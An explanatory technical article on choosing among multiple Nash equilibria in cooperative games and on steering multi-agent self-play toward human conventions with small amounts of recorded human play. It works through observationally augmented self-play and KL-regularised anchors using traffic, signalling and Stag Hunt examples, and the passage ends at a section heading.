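# Choosing among multiple Nash equilibria in cooperative games: fitting human data and steering self-play toward the conventions people use

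## Why agents trained with copies of themselves can learn the wrong convention

Many shared activities have several workable solutions, and the main requirement is that everyone uses the same one. Drivers keep to the right in the United States and to the left in Britain, and both rules prevent collisions. In game theory, the equilibrium selection problem is the question of which solution a group will or should settle on. It has become a practical problem in machine learning because an agent that practises with copies of itself in a simulator can get very good at a solution that no human uses. One family of remedies uses records of how people behave to steer the agent's training toward the human solution.

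Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road and each driver picks a side. Each gets one point if they pass safely and nothing if they collide. The first number in each cell is Driver 1's payoff.

| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1 keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most given the other players' strategies. If Driver 2 keeps left, Driver 1's best response is to keep left too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. In symbols, uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ, where uᵢ is the player's payoff, sᵢ their strategy and s₋ᵢ everyone else's. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. This game has three: both drivers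 keep left, both keep right, or each picks a side by tossing a fair coin, in which case they pass each other safely half the time.

Nash's theorem leaves open which equilibrium to expect. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, calls this a serious problem for any theory meant to advise rational players, since the advice has to be unique to be usable. In the driving game, for example, both drivers keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another. If Driver 1 follows the first and Driver 2 follows the second, they crash. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, call two equilibria incompatible when combining one player's strategy from the first with the other players' strategies from the second does not give an equilibrium. They use "convention" for the one of several possible equilibria that a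 group actually plays.

### Where self-play works and where it fails

In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies of itself, or other agents that are learning at the same time. Over many games, training makes the moves that earned more reward more likely. If the strategies stop changing, neither side can improve by changing its own strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Programs trained this way have beaten the best humans at Go and poker.

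Both are two-player zero-sum games in the versions those programs mastered: whatever one player wins, the other loses. In such games it does not matter which equilibrium self-play finds, and the proof is short. Let u be the amount the second player pays the first, and suppose (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both equilibria. Then

u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′).

The first inequality holds because the first player cannot gain by switching from a to a′. The second holds because the second player, at (a′, b′), cannot pay less by switching from b′ to b. Running the same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives

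u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b),

so all four numbers are equal. Every equilibrium has the same value, and a combined with b′ is an equilibrium too. An agent can learn a at home, meet an opponent who plays b′, and lose nothing by the mismatch. It also has a guarantee against everyone else, because no opponent can push it below that value. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, add a small qualification: the strategies are interchangeable against optimal opponents. Against a weak player, one equilibrium strategy may win more than another.

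The restriction to two players matters. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) gives the example of a three-player majority vote, also zero-sum, in which everyone voting 0 and everyone voting 1 are both equilibria. If a learner settled on 0 in self-play but its two opponents have settled on 1, it no longer gets an equal share and can secure one only by voting 1 too.

In the driving game the proof fails because one driver's loss is no longer the other's gain. Self-play will still find a matched pair of strategies, but whether it finds left or right depends on the random starting point. The training score is perfect either way, so nothing during training reveals a problem. Researchers can detect it with cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each run settles at random on left or right, so robots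 from different runs crash half the time.

Players who exchange signals have more arbitrary choices to make. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) uses a miniature version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. In this version, either of two signals can come to mean either of two actions, and separate training runs can settle on different meanings. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents on the full game with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run read the same hint as an instruction to play the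 second.

Even agents that score well in cross-play can share a convention that people don't use. For a trial with 20 members of a board game club, Hu and colleagues chose a stronger self-play agent, which still scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. It averaged 9.15 with the humans.

The payoffs determine how much a mismatch hurts the players and how an agent should respond. In common-payoff games, such as Hanabi and Overcooked (a video game in which players share a kitchen), every player receives the same reward. Nobody has a reason to mislead a partner, so the only obstacles are incompatible conventions and lack of skill.

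Other coordination games have private payoffs. Drivers each want to reach their own destination, but all want to avoid collisions. The players may even rank the equilibria differently. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants, so one restaurant gives them payoffs of 2 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 2. Each would still rather follow the established convention than eat alone.

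Mixed-motive games allow one player to gain at another's expense. Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, is the main example in this literature. These games can have conventions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes Robert Sugden's case of two people who want the same object. A convention that the holder fights and the other yields can be stable if both would rather yield than fight, even though each would prefer the other to yield every time. Self-play scores can mislead in these games, largely independently of arbitrary signals, because an agent may cooperate with its copies but not with other partners. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) had language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The larger models always cooperated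 with copies of themselves but ended up defecting when paired with a small model that defected.

### What theory offers for choosing an equilibrium

Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. He called such an option a focal point, meaning one that stands out and that people can converge on even though the payoffs do not favour it.

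David Lewis built on Schelling's idea in 1969. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes his account of convention as arguably the received one in philosophy. For Lewis, a regularity in a population's behavior in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, has roughly the same preferences over the outcomes, and wants everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be an alternative regularity that they would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone had followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge. The requirement of an alternative makes conventions arbitrary. Lewis held that a group arrives at a convention when chance, agreement or some striking feature first picks out an equilibrium, and precedent then makes it more and more salient.

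The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that an option's salience gives a person no reason to choose it unless there is also reason to expect the other person to choose it. Simulated agents have a more basic problem, because focal points depend on labels that mean something to the players through a shared background, as Hu and colleagues point out. Grand Central stands out to people who know New York, but for a learning algorithm it is one numbered option among many.

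John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried in 1988 to select equilibria from the payoffs alone. One of their criteria, payoff dominance, favours an equilibrium that gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibria do. Another, risk dominance, favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In a two-player game with two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

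The two criteria can disagree, and the standard example is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare separately. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, use these payoffs:

| | Hunter 2 goes for stag | Hunter 2 goes for hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 goes for stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunter 1 goes for hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

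Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria. Payoff dominance selects stag, because each hunter gets 9 instead of 7. But a hunter who deviates alone loses only 1 point from the stag equilibrium (9 − 8) and 7 from the hare equilibrium (7 − 0). Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 for stag and 49 for hare, so risk dominance selects hare. Stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 7/8 sure that the other will hunt stag.

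Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, and Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995. Colman and colleagues explain why the original ranking is hard to justify, even in a game where matching on one option pays both players 2, matching on the other pays both 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. A player who cares only about their own payoff has a reason to pick the better option only if the other player will pick it, and the other player is in the same position. Neither therefore has an independent reason to pick the better option, though nearly everyone does in practice. Cooperation looks even riskier in larger groups. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) consider a game where a successful stag hunt pays 1, a failed one pays 0, and the safe option pays x whatever the others do. With two players, the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant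 once x exceeds 1/2. If the hunt needs every member of the group, that threshold falls toward zero as the group grows, and by their formula it is about 0.18 for ten players.

The Stag Hunt also shows that machine-learning researchers use the word "convention" more loosely than Lewis did. Seumas Miller observed that hunting hare fails Lewis's test, because a hare hunter has no wish for the other player to hunt hare too. Lerer and Peysakhovich count it as a convention anyway, and *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) uses "equilibrium convention" for any joint policy that forms a Nash equilibrium in a cooperative game. The broader sense suits the engineering problem better, since an agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing, whether or not its partner's behavior meets Lewis's definition.

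Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance can determine which side of the road to drive on. The two equilibria, everyone on the left and everyone on the right, have the same payoffs, and a driver who deviates alone loses 1 point in either. Harsanyi and Selten required that a solution not depend on arbitrary labels. Swapping the words "left" and "right" leaves the driving table unchanged, so any rule that meets this requirement must treat the two sides alike. Their theory therefore has each driver randomise, which results in a crash half the time.

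A rule that ignores labels can succeed when one option is unlike the rest. Hu and colleagues imagine two strangers who each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both strangers guess among the nine, they score 1/9 on average, about 0.11, so the sensible choice is the tenth lever. Ordinary self-play never chooses it, because two copies that train together can agree on one of the better nine. In the driving game, neither side stands out. The side a country drives on depends on its history, so an agent can learn it only from someone who knows or by watching the traffic.

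### Adding human data to self-play

The simplest way to learn from watching people is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded behaviour. Each training example pairs a situation with the action a person took in it, and the policy learns to give those actions high probability. With enough data, it learns the convention along with the rest of their behaviour.

The weakness of behavioral cloning is that errors compound. The clone has learned only from situations that people got into. In driving, for example, one slightly wrong turn of the wheel puts the car somewhere a human driver would rarely be. The clone has few examples to go on there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Suppose it errs 1% of the time in familiar situations and, in the worst case, never recovers after its first error. Over 100 steps, the probability that it errs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. It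 spends an average of about 37 of those steps in error, compared with one if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

Self-play, by contrast, can generate unlimited experience, including experience of recovering from odd situations, but it mainly lacks the knowledge of which equilibrium to aim for. Supplying that knowledge may take very little data. Seeing one car keep right is enough to tell the two driving conventions apart, though far too little to learn steering from. Lerer and Peysakhovich build on the fact that a game usually has far fewer equilibria than possible policies, so a sample much too small for cloning can still single out one equilibrium. Their method, observationally augmented self-play, adds a few recorded moves to the objective that self-play maximises. Later methods often add a KL penalty, which grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of a policy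 cloned from people.

Two problems have to be solved for any of this to work, and success at one does not bring success at the other. The agent has to infer which convention is in force. If D is the set of recorded situations s and actions a, with Dᵢ the part that concerns player i, the direct approach is to search the equilibria of the game for the one that makes the record most likely:

maximise Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎∈Dᵢ log πᵢ(a | s), subject to πᵢ being a best response to π₋ᵢ for every player i.

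Here πᵢ is player i's policy and π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies. The driving game needs almost no search. In large games, nobody can list all the equilibria, and a record of play may also be consistent with more than one. Footage of a single car on a one-way street, for example, fits both driving conventions. The best-response condition is also a contestable assumption about people, since *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) predicted people's first attempts at 1,500 unfamiliar games better with prompted language models than with Nash equilibrium. However, those people were new to the games, and conventions form among people who have played for a while.

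The other problem is getting learning to reach the convention once the data have identified it. Every equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which learning ends up there. Suppose two copies in the Stag Hunt above start with the same probability of hunting stag, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and both shift toward whichever action currently has the higher expected payoff. They reach the stag equilibrium only if they start above 7/8, so seven runs in eight end with both hunting hare. Seeing two people catch a stag together would show which equilibrium they play, but it wouldn't change these odds unless it also changed the starting policies or the rewards.

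## Traffic, signalling and Stag Hunt: adding a few observed moves to self-play

Observationally augmented self-play (OSP) gives an agent a second objective during self-play, to reproduce a handful of recorded moves, which makes it more likely to learn a group's convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich first described the method in *Learning Existing Social Conventions in Markov Games* (2018), and the version they published in 2019 has the method's name in its title.

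A Markov game runs over many steps. At each step, the current state and the players' actions determine the rewards and the probability of each possible next state. In the problem Lerer and Peysakhovich set, the agent has an accurate simulator of such a game and a small set of state-action pairs recorded from the group it will join, but it cannot practise with the group. They assume that the group has settled on a stable convention, meaning that its members are playing some equilibrium of the game.

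### Finding the equilibrium that best fits the record

Under these assumptions, the ideal method is to search the equilibria for the one that best fits the record, which can greatly reduce the data needed. An agent that chooses among five actions in each of 100 situations has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, possible deterministic policies. A record that covers 20 of the situations still leaves about 10⁵⁶ policies possible. But if only two of the 10⁷⁰ policies belong to an equilibrium, one recorded move in a situation where they differ is enough to decide between them.

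The equilibria are hard to find. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that, for two-player games written out as a full table of payoffs, it is NP-hard to decide whether the first player ever uses a given action in any equilibrium. No known algorithm can answer this question quickly for every game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The ideal method would have to answer it even for a record of one move, because the likelihood of that move is above zero only if some equilibrium includes it.

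Their proof turns any logical formula into a game. The game always has an equilibrium in which both players choose a default action, plus exactly one more for each way of making the formula true. Checking for a second equilibrium therefore means checking whether the formula can be made true, and counting the equilibria means counting the ways to make it true, which is harder still.

These are worst-case results, and a particular game may be much easier. But a Markov game's payoff table also needs a row for every policy, which in the example above means 10⁷⁰ rows before the search begins. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore let self-play find an equilibrium and use the observed moves to influence which one it finds.

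### Starting self-play from the record

Forcing agents to play the recorded moves throughout training can create an equilibrium that the original game does not have. In an example from Lerer and Peysakhovich, five agents each choose A or B, and each scores a point for every other agent who makes the same choice. All five choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is all five choosing B. Suppose the record shows one agent choosing A, and training forces that agent to choose A every time. The other four can settle on B, where each scores 3 and would score only 1 by switching. This outcome is not stable in the original game, because the fifth agent scores 0 and would score 4 by switching to B.

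They avoid this by using the record only to choose where learning starts. They analyse a simple learning process, best-response dynamics, in a two-player game. Both players start with random policies, then take turns switching to the best response to the other's current policy. With a record, the starting policies use the recorded action in every recorded state and are random elsewhere. Learning then proceeds without the data. The rewards stay the same, so the equilibria do too.

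Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if a game meets a condition they call Markov strategic complements, this can only help. One policy is closer to an equilibrium than another if it takes the equilibrium's action in every state where the two policies differ. The condition holds if, when one player's policy moves closer to an equilibrium, the other player's best response also moves closer, or at least no further away. Economists use the term "strategic complements" for similar cases, such as when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The condition fails if one player partly adopting a convention gives the other a reason to abandon part of it.

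In a small example, two drivers meet at three junctions in a row. Each driver scores 1 point at every junction where both keep to the same side, and loses 2 points each time they switch sides between junctions. The best response is to use the other driver's most frequent side at all three junctions. A driver has eight possible starting policies, and the four with more lefts than rights lead to both drivers keeping left. If the record shows someone keeping left at the first junction, the starting policy has a left there, and six of the eight random draws lead to both keeping left. If the record also shows a left at the second junction, all eight do.

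The proof has two steps. The first shows that adding the recorded moves never stops self-play from reaching the group's convention. Suppose a starting policy leads to the convention after some number of best responses. Adding the recorded moves produces a policy that is closer to the convention. By the condition, the other player's best response is then also closer, as is the response to that response, and so on. When the original sequence reaches the convention, the new one must be there too, because no other policy is as close.

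The second step shows that some records help. If we change a starting policy that leads somewhere else to match the convention one state at a time, it eventually becomes the convention, so some single change must move it into the convention's basin of attraction. A record that includes the state where this happens will lead the policy from just before that change to the convention. For instance, a driver whose starting policy is left, right, right will end up keeping right, but a recorded left at the second junction is enough to make the driver end up keeping left.

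The theorem does not estimate how much the basin grows or how likely a random record is to include a state that matters. It also requires exact best responses, which a neural network only approximates.

### Keeping the record in the objective

A neural network has no separate entry for each state that a programmer could overwrite. Training it on a few recorded moves changes its behaviour in other states too, and it can generalise sensibly from those moves only after it has learned something about the game. OSP therefore uses the record throughout training. Each simulated agent i adjusts its policy to maximise

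Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎∈Dᵢ log πᵢ(a | s).

Here Jᵢ is the agent's expected reward, Dᵢ is the set of moves recorded for its role, and the anchor strength λ sets how much weight those moves get. The paper prints this as a loss with the wrong sign on the second term, so minimising it as printed would make the recorded moves less likely.

The agent's simulated partners have the same kind of objective, using the moves recorded for their own roles. The imitation term does not depend on how often the agents reach a recorded state, so it can teach them what to do in situations they would rarely reach by themselves.

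The Stag Hunt table shows how this changes the odds. Suppose both copies currently hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag earns 9p on average and hunting hare earns 8p + 7(1 − p), so the advantage of stag is 8p − 7. If the record contains n stag hunts by each player, the imitation term adds nλ/p to the incentive to hunt stag. Both copies then become more likely to hunt stag whenever

8p − 7 + nλ/p > 0.

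With λ = 1 and one recorded hunt per player, every run that starts above about 0.70 reaches the stag equilibrium. If starting points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is three runs in ten, up from one in eight. With two recorded hunts per player, the inequality holds for every p, so all runs reach the stag equilibrium.

The calculation also shows that the imitation term has a side effect: it creates an equilibrium that the Stag Hunt itself does not have. With one recorded hunt each, the runs that start below 0.70 settle where both players hunt stag about 18% of the time, rather than in pure hare hunting, because the imitation term pushes very low probabilities back up.

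Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that a constant λ can create new equilibria in this way, and suggest annealing it (reducing it toward zero during training) so that the agents finish by playing the original game. Annealing wouldn't fix the unsuccessful runs in this example, though. As λ shrank, players who hunted stag 18% of the time would shift to hunting only hare, while players who had already committed to stag would keep hunting it.

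They kept λ fixed at 1 in their experiments. The trained agents still coordinated with their partners, which suggested to them that any new equilibria had small basins of attraction. The theorem doesn't cover this procedure. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) point out in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* that the theoretical argument is about data used to initialise the model, while in practice OSP mixes in imitation throughout training.

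### Traffic: two conventions and 20 observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested OSP in three games. In each game, the new agent had to join a group of other trained agents, not people. They trained the group first and recorded its actions at regular intervals. They then used the record to train new agents with OSP, and paired a new agent with members of the original group. For comparison, they trained other agents on the record alone, which is behavioural cloning.

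This design largely guarantees that the partners play an equilibrium, as assumed, because self-play tends toward one when it converges. It also guarantees that all the recorded moves come from a single convention.

In the traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid. Each can move in four directions or stand still, and sees only nearby agents and the direction of its own goal. An agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and then gets a new goal. It loses 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained the agents for 800,000 episodes and phased in the collision penalty over the first half, because otherwise training could get stuck on a policy of never moving.

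Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and the others on the right. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with, but earned much less when moved into a group with the other convention.

Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to guide OSP to the right side of the road. OSP only had to learn from them which of two sides the agents use. An agent standing still may not reveal its side, but even if only one move in five is informative, 20 independent observations will include at least one informative move 99% of the time.

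Cloning had to learn everything, including how to steer, from the same 20 moves, and it failed badly. The chart of test rewards, which covers up to 128 observations per agent, has an axis that runs from −10 to 5 for OSP but extends down to −200 for cloning.

### Signalling: 20 symbols and three landmarks

Unlike driving on the left or right, a language involves many choices. The second experiment used a game with a speaker, a listener and three landmarks, coloured red, green and blue. In each episode, one landmark is the goal, and only the speaker knows which. The speaker can send any of 20 symbols, and the listener moves around. Both get more reward the closer the listener is to the goal.

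With 20 symbols and three landmarks, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages that give each landmark a different symbol. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe this as a minimum, since a speaker could also use several symbols for the same landmark. As they expected, speakers and listeners from separate training runs could not communicate.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 135 replicates with varying amounts of data, adding the observed moves to the training of either a speaker or a listener. Cloning worked for the speaker, which only has to learn which symbol goes with each of three goals, but failed for the listener, which has to interpret the symbol and find its way to the landmark from wherever it is. With fewer than 1,024 observations, the cloned listener's reward was too low to appear on the chart. OSP produced good listeners with what they call a relatively small number of observations.

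The listener needs much less data if we assume equilibrium. Suppose the record shows that symbol 7 means red. If the listener's policy is a best response, it must go toward the red landmark when it hears symbol 7, whatever its starting position. A clone would need examples from many positions to learn the same thing. OSP can learn navigation by practising in the simulator, so it needs the record only to learn what the symbols mean.

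The assumption helps very little with learning the vocabulary itself. Suppose the record shows the symbols for red and green but not for blue. The speaker needs a symbol for blue that differs from the other two, which leaves 18 of the 6,840 languages. Without that requirement, 20 would remain. The payoffs do not favour any of the 18, so a new speaker that settles on one at random has a 1 in 18 chance of matching the group. If it does not match, its listener will not recognise its symbol for blue, and blue is the goal in a third of episodes.

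A listener in the same position could work out the answer by elimination, because any unfamiliar symbol must mean blue. But self-play gives it little practice at this. Its training partner will settle on one symbol for blue and stop using the other 17, and the group it later joins will probably use one of those 17.

Even eliminating two candidates requires more than the equilibrium assumption, because signalling games also have equilibria in which communication fails. If the speaker's symbols are unrelated to the goal, the listener does best to ignore them, and if the listener ignores them, the speaker gains nothing by choosing them carefully. The count of 6,840 includes only languages that identify every landmark, so using it means assuming that the group communicates successfully.

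The record therefore has to cover every arbitrary association separately. If each observation shows the symbol for a randomly chosen landmark, it takes 5.5 observations on average to see all three. With 100 landmarks, it would take about 519. Later communication methods are meant to reduce the number of these observations needed by using other kinds of evidence, such as recordings of signals without the situations that prompted them.

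### Stag Hunt: a convention that self-play never found

Ordinary self-play can reach the group's convention by luck in the traffic and signalling games, but it never did in the third experiment, which used a version of the Stag Hunt. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) had introduced this version, which takes place on an 8 by 8 grid with one stag and two plants. Stepping on a plant earns 1 point. If both agents step on the stag at the same moment, each earns 5, but an agent that steps on it alone earns nothing. Whatever an agent steps on then reappears elsewhere, and a game lasts 100 rounds.

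Early in training, the agents have almost no chance to discover that hunting is worthwhile. As a rough estimate, an agent wandering at random spends 1/64 of its time on any given square, so it steps on about three plants per game, while both agents land on the stag together about once in 41 games. Foraging earns around 3 points per game and accidental hunting about 0.12. Each agent learns to forage, which makes hunting even less rewarding for the other.

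Peysakhovich and Lerer's own remedy, which used no observations, was to train agents to value their partner's reward as well as their own. They proved that in the two-action Stag Hunt this enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting, even if only one agent is prosocial. With payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, if both agents weigh the two rewards equally, hunting stag is the better choice once the other's probability of hunting exceeds 3/8, instead of 7/8. But this method always favours hunting, so it would prepare an agent badly for a group that forages, whereas OSP can steer toward either convention, depending on the observed moves.

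To test OSP, Lerer and Peysakhovich needed partners who hunted, which ordinary self-play would not produce. They trained the partners in a modified game where plants were worth nothing and stepping on the stag alone earned 0.1. They then recorded these hunters' moves and used up to 2,048 observations per agent to train new agents in the original game.

Self-play without the observed moves did not reach joint hunting in any replicate, but OSP often did with moderate amounts of data. When paired with the hunters, OSP agents earned almost as much as two hunters who had trained together. They also earned more than ordinary self-play agents playing with their own training partners, because those pairs only foraged. Cloning alone again did not produce a good hunter.

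This result is stronger evidence for OSP than the traffic result, because the recorded moves steered learning to an equilibrium that the agents' own experience led them away from. In the traffic game, the recorded moves only had to break a tie between two conventions that self-play reaches anyway. OSP can reach the stag-hunting equilibrium because it trains the simulated partner, as well as the agent, on recorded hunting moves. As the partner starts to hunt, the agent has more chances to catch the stag with it, and the reward also begins to favor hunting.

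The hunters may not have been playing an exact equilibrium of the original game. They were trained with plants worth nothing, so they had no reason to step on a plant that lay directly on their way to the stag, even though this would have earned them a point in the original game. OSP coped with these imperfect partners, but the partners all still pursued the same goal consistently. Human partners can depart from equilibrium in many other ways, and Lerer and Peysakhovich left to future work the question of whether OSP can produce agents that coordinate with people.

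## Games with known equilibria: what a penalty for leaving observed play selects

The imitation term in OSP applies only in states that appear in the record. Most later methods first train a policy on the record by behavioural cloning, which gives action probabilities in every state, and then penalise the agent for moving away from this anchor policy, written τ. In games small enough to solve by hand, we can calculate which equilibria remain under the penalty. The answer depends on the payoffs and the starting policy as well as the human data.

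### The penalty and its best response

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy π and an anchor τ in a given state, it is

KL(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

A policy's divergence from human play is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose people choose action A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A policy that always chooses A has a divergence of log(1/0.7), or 0.36, and one that always chooses B has a divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.20. If people never choose B, any policy that sometimes chooses it has an infinite divergence.

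Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, subtract this divergence from the payoff in a search method they built for Diplomacy. Each player maximises

Σₐ π(a)u(a) − λ KL(π‖τ),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the other players' current policies. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must make no difference, so the derivative has to be the same for every action:

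u(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ = constant.

Solving for π(a) gives the best response:

π(a) = τ(a) exp(u(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(b) exp(u(b)/λ) over all actions b. *FERPO* (2026) derives a similar formula and has a short proof that the solution is unique. In the present case, the penalised payoff of any policy π equals λ log Z minus λ times its divergence from the best response, so only the best response itself reaches the maximum.

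With two actions, the formula is easier to read as log odds:

log(π(A)/π(B)) = log(τ(A)/τ(B)) + (u(A) − u(B))/λ.

If both actions have the same payoff, the agent chooses between them with the same odds as humans do. A difference in payoff shifts those odds, and the shift is larger when λ is smaller.

If the anchor is uniform, τ cancels and π(a) is proportional to exp(u(a)/λ). When every player responds to the others this way, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some probability. The divergence from a uniform anchor over n actions is log n minus the entropy of π, so penalizing it is equivalent to rewarding randomness, as *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) does. A cloned anchor keeps the same mathematics and adds information about what people do.

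### Two conventions and a 70% anchor

Consider two players who each choose A or B and score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is the driving game with new labels. Both players have an anchor that chooses A 70% of the time. If the other player chooses A with probability q, then A pays q and B pays 1 − q. The log odds of A, log(q/(1 − q)), are written logit q. At a fixed point, where neither player wants to change, both choose A with the same probability q, and

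logit q = logit 0.7 + (2q − 1)/λ.

The table gives the solutions. If both players start with a probability of A above the dividing point, they end up at the A convention. If both start below it, they end up at the B convention.

| λ | Probability of A at the A convention | How often players match there | Dividing point | Probability of A at the B convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 70% | none | none |
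| 0.5 | 0.93 | 87% | none | none |
| 0.3 | 0.983 | 97% | none | none |
| 0.25 | 0.992 | 98% | 0.27 | 0.069 |
| 0.2 | 0.997 | 99% | 0.36 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | over 99.9% | 0.45 | 0.0001 |

At λ = 0.3, training reaches the A convention from any starting point. Two players who copied the anchor would match 58% of the time, so the penalised players keep the human convention and follow it much more reliably. At λ = 0.2, training can also reach the B convention. If starting points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 36% of runs end there, compared with half without an anchor.

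The change happens at λ ≈ 0.27. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) solves an equation of the same form for agents that choose higher-payoff actions more often but keep exploring. It gives the exact condition for three solutions and shows that the middle one is always unstable and that the starting point decides between the other two. By that condition, both conventions survive below λ = 0.5 with a uniform anchor. Moving the anchor to 70% A lowers the limit for B to 0.27, and moving it to 90% lowers it to 0.18, so more one-sided human data need less weight to eliminate B.

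An easier way to reach the A convention is to start training from the anchor. The dividing point is never above one half, so players who start at 70% A reach the A convention at any λ in the table. The penalty matters more if training starts from a random policy, or if noise during training could push the players across the dividing point.

Jacob and colleagues prove that, in a game with any number of players and any payoffs, the divergence of their method's average policy from the anchor is eventually at most D/λ, where D bounds the possible rewards. In the matching game, D is 1 and always choosing B has a divergence of 1.20, so the theorem excludes that policy only when λ exceeds 1/1.20 ≈ 0.83. At that λ, players at the A convention choose A only 84% of the time. The theorem guarantees some similarity to human play but is too loose to determine which convention the players reach. A second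 theorem, that the result is close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, covers only two-player zero-sum games.

### Reversing the KL direction

KL divergence is not symmetric. Machine-learning papers call KL(π‖τ) the reverse KL and KL(τ‖π) the forward KL. The forward version averages over what people do:

KL(τ‖π) = Σₐ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a)).

OSP's imitation term adds up log π(a) over the n recorded moves in a state, where π is the agent's policy. If τ is the frequency of each action among those moves, the sum equals −n KL(τ‖π) plus a constant. KL(τ‖π) becomes infinite if the agent never takes an action that people sometimes take, which explains why OSP's pull toward hunting stag became so strong when the players almost never hunted it.

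*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) treats the two penalties side by side and derives a separate best response for each. Under the forward penalty, the same method as before gives

π(a) = λτ(a)/(ν − u(a)),

where the constant ν makes the probabilities sum to 1. Payoffs now enter through a fraction instead of an exponential, so the policy moves toward a pure convention more slowly. In the matching game at λ = 0.2, the A convention has players choosing A 94% of the time, compared with 99.7% under the reverse penalty. The B convention still exists, but players there choose A 22% of the time instead of 2%. It disappears at λ ≈ 0.21 instead of 0.27. Neither direction removes the dependence on the starting point when λ is small.

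The direction of the KL penalty also matters when a policy cannot represent everything people do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the forward KL tends to spread a policy over all the common behaviours, while the reverse KL lets it concentrate on one. Suppose human drivers pass an obstacle on either side, but the policy's steering angles must follow a single bell curve. Fitting the policy with the forward KL centres the curve between the two routes, on the obstacle. Fitting it with the reverse KL can centre the curve on one of the routes. A policy for the matching game can copy any anchor exactly, so this problem does not arise there.

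Jacob and colleagues note that standard tree search, which they used for chess and Go, implicitly applies the forward penalty, while their Diplomacy method applies the reverse. They did not find the exact form of the penalty critical. But they measured playing strength and how well their agents predicted human moves, and neither measure shows which of several conventions training would reach from another starting point.

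### When the payoffs favour another equilibrium

In the matching game, the anchor only has to break a tie. The Stag Hunt is harder because hunting hare is risk-dominant, and theory on regularised learning suggests that risk dominance matters greatly.

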